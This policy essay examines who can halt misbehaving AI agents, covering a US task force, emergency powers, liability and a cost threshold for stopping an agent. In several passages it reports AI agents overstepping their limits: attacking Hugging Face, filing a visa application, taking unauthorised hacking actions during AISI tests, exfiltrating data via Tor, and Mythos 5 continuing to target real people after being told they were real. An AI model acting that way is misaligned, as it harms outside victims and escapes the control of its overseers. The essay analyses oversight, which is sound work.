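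Accounts differ on who would benefit. The Egyptian summary names AI companies. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes help for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report being attacked. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Two of the three accounts therefore describe helping victims, which also makes more sense. A water company with reasonable defences shouldn't be fined because an agent got through them, and if it expects a fine, it may not report the attack.

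Relief for the agent's developer would be harder to justify. The dilemma is the same as in Australia, since a candid report helps prevent the next incident but, as Hoefer points out, could also help a prosecutor. A careless developer may need protection for its report to speak openly, but not general relief from enforcement.

In either version the Force could only recommend. Each agency decides whether to hold back, and a federal agency's restraint does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026, and only Congress can renew it.

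### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, describes the task force's functions. It organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevents conflicts between offices, recommends priorities, and drafts guidance on prosecutions and how to judge a company's compliance. It is also the department's contact point for Clayton's group. Two senior department officials lead the task force, and it has members from the FBI and the National Security Division.

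Unlike Clayton's group, prosecutors can bring charges and obtain search warrants. But the memo mainly concerns people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal organisations and fraudsters. As in Australia, hacking law is hard to apply to an agent that misbehaves on its own, since nobody at Anthropic intended the visa application. Clayton's rule for AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", is simpler than the law his colleagues would have to apply.

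Prosecutors may also have to tell the task force when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. Bracewell sees no separate approval requirement in the memo, but expects that the extra step will tend to slow investigations. Avoiding contradictory cases against one company seems worth the delay, provided that nobody has to wait for an answer while an agent is still running.

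The new task force has also absorbed an older one, which the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that it thought inconsistent with national policy. The same lawyers could therefore have to support the Force's demand for incident reports while contesting state AI laws. Those laws could include California's SB 53, one of the few American laws that require a developer to report anything.

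### Can existing law do the job?

The administration argues that companies are already responsible for their products and that the government mostly needs to coordinate its actions. Clayton has said that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but he has also said that officials should stay informed without holding developers back. He points to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, worked out with the industry how to manage risk.

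This arrangement has considerable advantages. The Force gives the US government four named people who can call one another, which the Australian government lacked in September. It published its demands a day after Anthropic contacted the State Department. A statute would have taken much longer, and one drafted in the summer of 2026 would probably have covered hacking but overlooked models that fill in forms.

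The comparison with finance is weaker than it looks, because banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can order them to stop an unsafe practice. A similar problem affects the idea of a self-regulatory organisation that AI companies would set up with Clayton's permission. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports the idea in an account of the priorities proposed by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The law generally requires American stockbrokers to belong to such a body, which can fine or expel them, whereas an AI company that disliked a ruling could resign.

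Two Democrats in Congress have criticized the initiative. Lori Trahan said that it lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubted whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Trahan's point about durability is the stronger one, because the president created the initiative by announcement and can dissolve it the same way. The six companies can also drop their voluntary accord when he leaves office.

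A law could also protect the companies. Lutnick's letter showed that officials with no defined power over AI can still hurt a developer in many ways, and a company can't easily predict when they will do so. Anthropic told investors in its October stock-market filing that its public positions on AI policy might lead to selective investigations or visa action against its staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Anthropic listed these as possible risks and did not claim that any visa action had begun. But the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. A company in that position might reasonably hesitate to volunteer an embarrassing report. A statute that fixed the trigger, the deadline and the penalty would give officials less room to treat their critics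 more harshly, and a company could appeal to a court.

Congress has done little in this direction. On 18 November, Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would investigate major incidents and recommend changes, with rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Each investigation would need a majority vote of its members, and the board could not regulate or punish anyone. It could outlast a 120-day task force and help settle what went wrong in a case like Hugging Face, but it would have no role in stopping an attack.

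### Promoting AI and protecting people from it

Trump told the Force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. These goals are often compatible, since another attack like the one on Hugging Face would also harm the American industry. They conflict when safety requires a long halt at a leading American company while Chinese developers continue.

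The United States has combined promotion and regulation in one agency before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress that it was too lenient with the industry. In 1974, Congress split the agency and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs today's resident inspectors. The new agency could still hesitate to act against the industry, as its delay at Davis-Besse showed, but its staff did not also have to promote nuclear power.

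A double mandate does limited damage when a group's job is to write a report. Somebody in government has to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, and readers can argue with the result. The conflict would be much more serious if Congress gave the same group the power to order a stop. An official who has promised the president a lead over China is poorly placed to decide, in an emergency, whether the leading company's most valuable training run should continue.

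The public has some representation in the Force. Voters elected the president, he chose the four leaders, and the Senate confirmed each of them to his main post. This gives them a better claim to act for the public than trustees who choose one another. Ferguson also runs an agency that ordinarily works to protect consumers.

But no consumer or civil liberties organisation has a reported seat. Hindustan Times names David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as the outside participants. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports Trump's statement that the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the White House later promised to "engage with" consumer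 and civil liberties groups. These groups can give their opinion, but nothing published entitles them to see an incident report or receive an answer. The six companies met officials in December and helped to set the dates for their own compliance.

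## What the cases share, and to whom the overseers answer

The Super Intelligence Force has four named leaders but can't order a company to stop anything. Some other overseers have the power to stop something but no named person to use it, and others can see a danger only after it has passed. The table compares them, along with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

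| Case, and who is named | Whom they represent | What they can see | What they can stop | How fast | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire: the first qualified firefighter to arrive | The public | The fire, and reports from every crew | The work of any crew | Minutes | For visiting teams, the official responsible for the land |
| Swedish workplace: an elected or union-appointed colleague | Workers in her area | The workplace and the employer's documents | Dangerous work | At once | Her union; the state authority rules on disputed stops |
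| Australia, September 2026: nobody, only a public inbox | The public | What OpenAI chose to send | Access to its own portal | 36 hours to open the email | Ministers and parliament |
| OpenAI, July 2026: on-call staff | The company | Alarms and internal logs | Test runs, though it is unclear who had the final say | Over five hours to begin, ten days to reach the last copy | Mostly OpenAI itself |
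| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its chair, Zico Kolter | The public, through the charity's mission | Safety information that the company's directors receive | Releases, but not internal use | Not public | The charity's board and two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's trust: up to five trustees | The public and stockholders | What the company shares | Nothing directly | Slow, because they must first change the directors | One another; a stockholder supermajority can change the trust |
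| METR's team at Anthropic: six evaluators | Nobody formally | Most internal systems | Nothing | No power to stop | METR, and readers of its reports |
| European Commission: no particular official | The EU public | Companies' reports, and what it demands from them | A model's sale in the EU | Days at best | EU courts and the European Parliament |
| California's emergency office: a reporting portal | Californians | What developers report | Nothing | No power to stop | The governor and legislature |
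| Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton and three vice chairs | Americans, through the president | What agencies and companies tell it | Nothing as a group | No power to stop | The president |
| AISI: a government institute | The British public, through ministers | Models that developers lend it | Its own tests | About an hour in July 2026 | Ministers |

In the table, work stops fastest when people halt it at their own site. OpenAI's committee and the European Commission are the two bodies outside an AI company's management that can block a model, and their clearest power is to keep it from customers. But most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were in training or testing, where in practice only the organisation running them could stop them in time.

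Most of the reviewers in the last column oversee a body as a whole, by replacing its members or hearing complaints about it. Sweden is the only case in which an outside authority routinely decides whether a particular disputed stop was justified, usually within a day or two. In the other cases, the only people who judge an officer's stop are often the colleagues whose work she interrupted.

### When stopping is worth the cost

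An overseer can halt something harmless or leave something dangerous running, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let C be the cost of stopping, L the loss if the danger is real and nobody stops it, and e the share of that loss that a stop would prevent. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping saves p × e × L on average. Society should therefore stop when

p × e × L > C, or p > C/(eL).

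Suppose that halting a widely used agent costs $50 million, that the feared loss is $10 billion, and that a halt would prevent 80% of it. The halt is worth its cost if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 50/(0.8 × 10,000), or about 0.6%, so it can be justified even when the danger is very probably imaginary.

Suppose the overseer loses the same promotion whichever mistake she makes. She loses it with probability 1 − p if she stops the agent, because that is the chance of a false alarm, and with probability p if she leaves it running. She therefore does better by waiting until p reaches 50%, 80 times the threshold that would be best for society.

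An overseer who does use the right threshold will usually look bad at her job to anyone who judges her by the share of her halts that uncovered a real danger. If she halts 160 agents, each with a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, about 159 of the halts will turn out to be unnecessary. Together the halts cost $8 billion, which is as much as the one useful halt saves.

Punishing missed dangers more severely can correct this only if the penalty for a false alarm is mild. If the penalty is F for a false alarm and M for a missed danger, she waits until p reaches F/(F + M). Lowering that threshold to 0.6% requires M to be about 159 times F. If a false alarm means an unpleasant week, a missed danger would have to mean three unpleasant years, which is imaginable. But if she can lose her job over a false alarm, no employer has a punishment 159 times worse, so the only way to reach the right threshold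 is to reduce the penalty for false alarms.

The 0.6% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the feared loss is $100 million, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and the overseer should usually leave the agent running. The threshold also rises, from 0.6% to 5%, if the company takes so long to find every copy of the agent that a halt prevents only 10% of the $10 billion loss. A duty officer therefore has good reason to act on weaker evidence when the developer practises its shutdowns.

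Nobody on a night shift can tell a 0.3% danger from a 1% danger, so the formula is more useful for writing rules in advance. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for doubtful alerts, night staff don't have to estimate the danger. Such a rule also suits small halts, which cost far less than $50 million.

### Protecting an honest stop

The most direct way to reduce the penalty for false alarms is to protect anyone who stops work in good faith, as Sweden and Queensland protect their safety representatives. An AI developer could promise not to dismiss, demote or sue an officer who honestly believed there was a danger and can explain why, but a statute would protect her more firmly.

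A later review should judge the stop on what the officer knew when she made it, which is hard to do once the outcome is known. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly. A review panel could guard against this bias by reading the evidence available at the time and writing down its judgement before it learns whether the danger was real.

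It would also help if the officer published a paragraph of reasons for each stop, covering what she saw, what she halted and for how long. Outsiders could then compare her decisions over several years, and she could leave out details that might help an attacker. She should also record her reasons when she investigates an alarm and lets the work continue. Otherwise the record will show only the stops, and managers will be able to add up the losses from her caution without being able to weigh them against the harm it may have prevented.

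The usual objection is that protection makes officers careless, and the formula supports it. If F is zero, F/(F + M) is zero, so an officer who loses nothing from false alarms will halt an agent over the slightest doubt. At $50 million each, a hundred such halts a year would cost $5 billion, and a hospital that relied on the agent might reasonably switch suppliers.

So the protection needs limits. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA programme have generally escaped penalties since the 1970s. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot whom the regulator has found in violation within the past five years can't rely on it. An AI developer could similarly protect each honest stop but review an officer's record as a whole. An officer should not be penalised for a single halt over a strange login that proved innocent,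 but she should lose the job if she stops five runs in a month and can't give a reason for any of them.

Somebody outside the commercial side of the company should make that decision, because a product manager whose launch was delayed by an overseer will find it easy to believe that she was careless.

### Blame without control

A company that names one person to handle emergencies may be naming someone to blame, a risk that arguments for the practice tend to neglect. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this with the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident she had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

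One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that public attention focused on them and largely overlooked the designers, managers and regulators.

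She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This case is less clear because investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. The driver had some control and deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person convicted.

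An AI company could easily create a moral crumple zone if it followed the advice to name a duty officer and did nothing else. Suppose OpenAI had named one in June 2026, but nobody had told her about the agents' message board and she had no tool to stop every copy of a model. She could hardly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but journalists would have found her name on the plan and might have blamed her.

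A company can check for this before it appoints anyone by running a drill in which the candidate has to find and halt a misbehaving agent, using only the information and tools she would have in the job. If she fails because the tools don't work, the company finds out before a real emergency. She should also put her requests in writing, so that if she asks for hacking tests to be monitored and an executive refuses, there is a record of who accepted the risk.

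The idea can also become an excuse. A duty officer who ignored a clear alarm may say that she was only a crumple zone, and her managers may say that the system was too complex for anyone to control. Somebody therefore has to establish how much control each person really had. Outsiders still can't do this for most decisions at OpenAI.

### Who declares the emergency

So far the worry has been that overseers will intervene too little. A government that gives officials the power to shut down AI systems also has to worry that they may use it too widely or refuse to give it up.

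*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, draws on the dictatorship of the Roman republic. The Senate judged that there was an emergency, and a consul then appointed a dictator, who had sweeping powers for at most six months. Ferejohn and Pasquino saw value in having others decide that Rome needed a dictator, because someone with special powers has an obvious reason to find emergencies and to prolong them.

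Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, contrast Rome with the United States, where the president typically announces the crisis and Congress then gives him new powers at his request. Congress usually doesn't repeal these powers, so they can be used later, sometimes in very different circumstances. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 is arguably an example, since officials used export law to take an online service offline. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, only 18 days after imposing them (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). But neither a court nor Congress had to approve the order in the meantime.

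Separation can also fail. The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted a legislative assembly to confirm the emergency while the government used the powers. The assembly could revoke the powers at any time and later compensate people who had to submit to them. The Mises Institute objects that the people in the two bodies may have the same interests, in which case splitting the decision achieves little. For example, if the Super Intelligence Force declared an AI emergency and the Commerce Department acted on it, both would answer to the same president.

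Hayek's compensation would make the government pay for a false alarm and reduce the losses of a developer that had done nothing wrong. But a developer whose staff had failed to monitor an agent should not receive $50 million because officials halted it, so the payment would have to depend on how the developer had behaved.

Congress tried to restrain presidents with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Yale Review's *What Is An Emergency?* recounts that the Act requires a president to specify which statutory powers he will use and provides for congressional review. That review has been weak. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress can end an emergency only with a measure that the president may veto. The emergency declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A state of emergency is much easier to control if it expires unless renewed.

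### The Cato proposals, and the problem of speed

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied this reasoning to AI, mainly out of concern about state governors. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any "man-made" event, and let a governor who declares one suspend regulations or take over private property. Several states limited these powers only after their governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, for instance, Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

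Cato wants legislators to limit governors' emergency powers over AI before an emergency occurs. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an AI company's internal warning that no outsider had examined. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire after a fixed term, and each renewal would need new evidence and another vote. The legislature would list the powers a governor may use in an AI incident and leave out the most sweeping ones.

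The limits on duration and scope seem right. A governor who needs to disconnect an agent from a power grid doesn't need to suspend unrelated laws or seize private property. The strict trigger is harder to defend, because it may prevent a governor from acting until the harm is done. Cato replies that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis. This is true of the 14-day vote and the fixed term, which take effect later. But if a governor needs an independent finding before acting, somebody has to produce it within those hours, and a proper investigation could take weeks.

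Cato is also too dismissive of internal warnings. In most of the incidents of 2026, the developer had the best evidence, and for a time the only evidence. A company has little reason to invent a danger in its own product, since it loses money if officials believe the warning. A warning about a competitor's product deserves more suspicion.

Legislators could resolve much of this by setting a higher threshold for broader emergency powers. A credible warning from inside a company might justify halting that company's agent for 48 hours. Officials would need an independent finding to extend the halt or apply it to other companies, and a vote of the legislature to continue it beyond two weeks. The official who ordered the first halt might still be wrong, but the mistake would be fairly small and the halt would expire on its own.

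The 14-day vote would help less in short incidents than Cato suggests. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a legislature would have voted after it was over. The vote would have been a useful judgement on the governor's conduct, but it would not have restrained him during the attack.

### When the overseer causes the danger

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute created this danger through its own test, which was meant to find dangerous abilities in other organisations' models.

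AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at their most capable. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those runs. That is about one in five of the 43 runs it took part in, compared with about one in 12 for the exercise as a whole.

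The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when a monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Their response was much faster than OpenAI's nine days earlier, though AISI had a far smaller operation to shut down. AISI had no monitor designed to watch this test as it ran, and an important part of the defence came from an outside software maintainer, who refused the agent's malicious code.

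The institute openly admitted that some of the agents had received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its limits. It also said that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Both were failures of judgement by people at the institute, and somebody has to be able to question those people about them.

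Formally, ministers hold AISI to account, since it belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". He was right about the hour after the alarm, but his statement left out the three days before it. A minister who is responsible for an institute and proud of it is not the best person to look for its faults, although Parliament can question him.

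AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. These findings about the model are valuable, but AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither could give an independent account of its own part.

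In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. No review seems to have appeared by early December. METR has the necessary skills, but it also tests AI agents, so it might be too forgiving of a mistake it could have made itself. It has also had a team inside Anthropic since October.

Britain has dealt with a similar conflict. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in Surrey after the virus escaped through faulty drains at Pirbright, a site where a publicly funded laboratory and a vaccine company worked with it. The environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected the site but was also a major customer of the laboratory. An official review recommended moving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, which did not depend on the laboratory's research, and the government did so.

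The same reasoning suggests that somebody other than AISI should approve its most dangerous tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute was resuming most of its testing after pausing its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC's chief technology officer had already warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. At present, AISI appears to make the decision to restart itself, with advice from the NCSC. The NCSC would be a natural choice to approve a restart, because it understands hacking and doesn't need the test results to justify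 its existence.

Even if the NCSC then needed an overseer too, the chain could be short in practice because each reviewer has a narrower job than the one before. The NCSC would only need to check whether a test could reach outsiders. Reviewers can also check one another. GitHub, the software platform where the agents did much of their damage, had its own records and confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

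AISI is also weak because it does not approve or ban models and depends on developers to lend them voluntarily (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*). In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). A developer can therefore withhold a model because the evaluator's tests are unsafe, which is reasonable, or just as easily because the evaluator asks awkward questions. A legal duty to submit models would protect the institute's independence. It would also make outside control of its tests more important, because developers could no longer respond to carelessness by withholding their models.

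### What legal liability adds

After an AI agent has done harm, courts can make somebody pay for it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion in Washington in October about how this might work. A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would help Hugging Face show a failure to take precautions, but Hugging Face might struggle to prove a large loss. A victim might also argue that the agent was a defective product. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, argued that the law would focus on the company's conduct rather than on the model.

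Criminal law fits less well. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, says it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its developer. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested concentrating on people who build models to commit crimes, which would leave out every developer that has disclosed an accidental break-in.

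In the same article, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer, compared the developers to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The traditional rule for tigers is stricter than he implies. In most American states, the owner of a wild animal has to pay for the injuries it causes even if he locked the cage carefully. Applying that rule to AI agents would spare victims the difficult task of finding out which precautions a developer had neglected. It would also make developers pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, so some developers might stop testing dangerous abilities.

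Liability can correct a developer's threshold for stopping. In the earlier example, a company that expected to pay for the whole $10 billion loss would halt its agent at a 0.6% chance of danger. If it expected to pay only a tenth, because victims couldn't prove their case or the company would go bankrupt first, it would wait until the chance reached about 6%. An exemption from liability would raise its threshold further. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption and that he opposed it.

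Compulsory insurance could help if a company goes bankrupt. The panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a limit. This gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The panellists pointed out that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and because several companies' systems may share a weakness, so an insurer could face many claims at once.

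Even a generous insurance scheme pays only after the damage is done. Hugging Face could not have sued anyone during the attack because it didn't know whose agents were attacking it. A lawsuit can take years, and McCabe notes that courts have hardly tested how existing law applies to AI. A judge can act within days to order a company to stop, but someone must first identify the company and bring evidence.

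Liability can also slow the response. A developer's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible to the victim in the first hours, since anything it says could become evidence. American law already limits this risk for repairs. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Legislators could protect prompt warnings to victims in a similar way.

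The incentive also works on the company as a whole, and its employees may not share it. Shareholders would pay most of a $10 billion judgement, while an engineer who halts a profitable agent over a false alarm has to face her colleagues afterwards. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to give her the authority to stop the agent, protect her when she is wrong and pay for a deputy. If the company has done none of this before an agent starts attacking a hospital, the prospect of a trial several years later will not help the people on duty work out which of them should shut the agent down.
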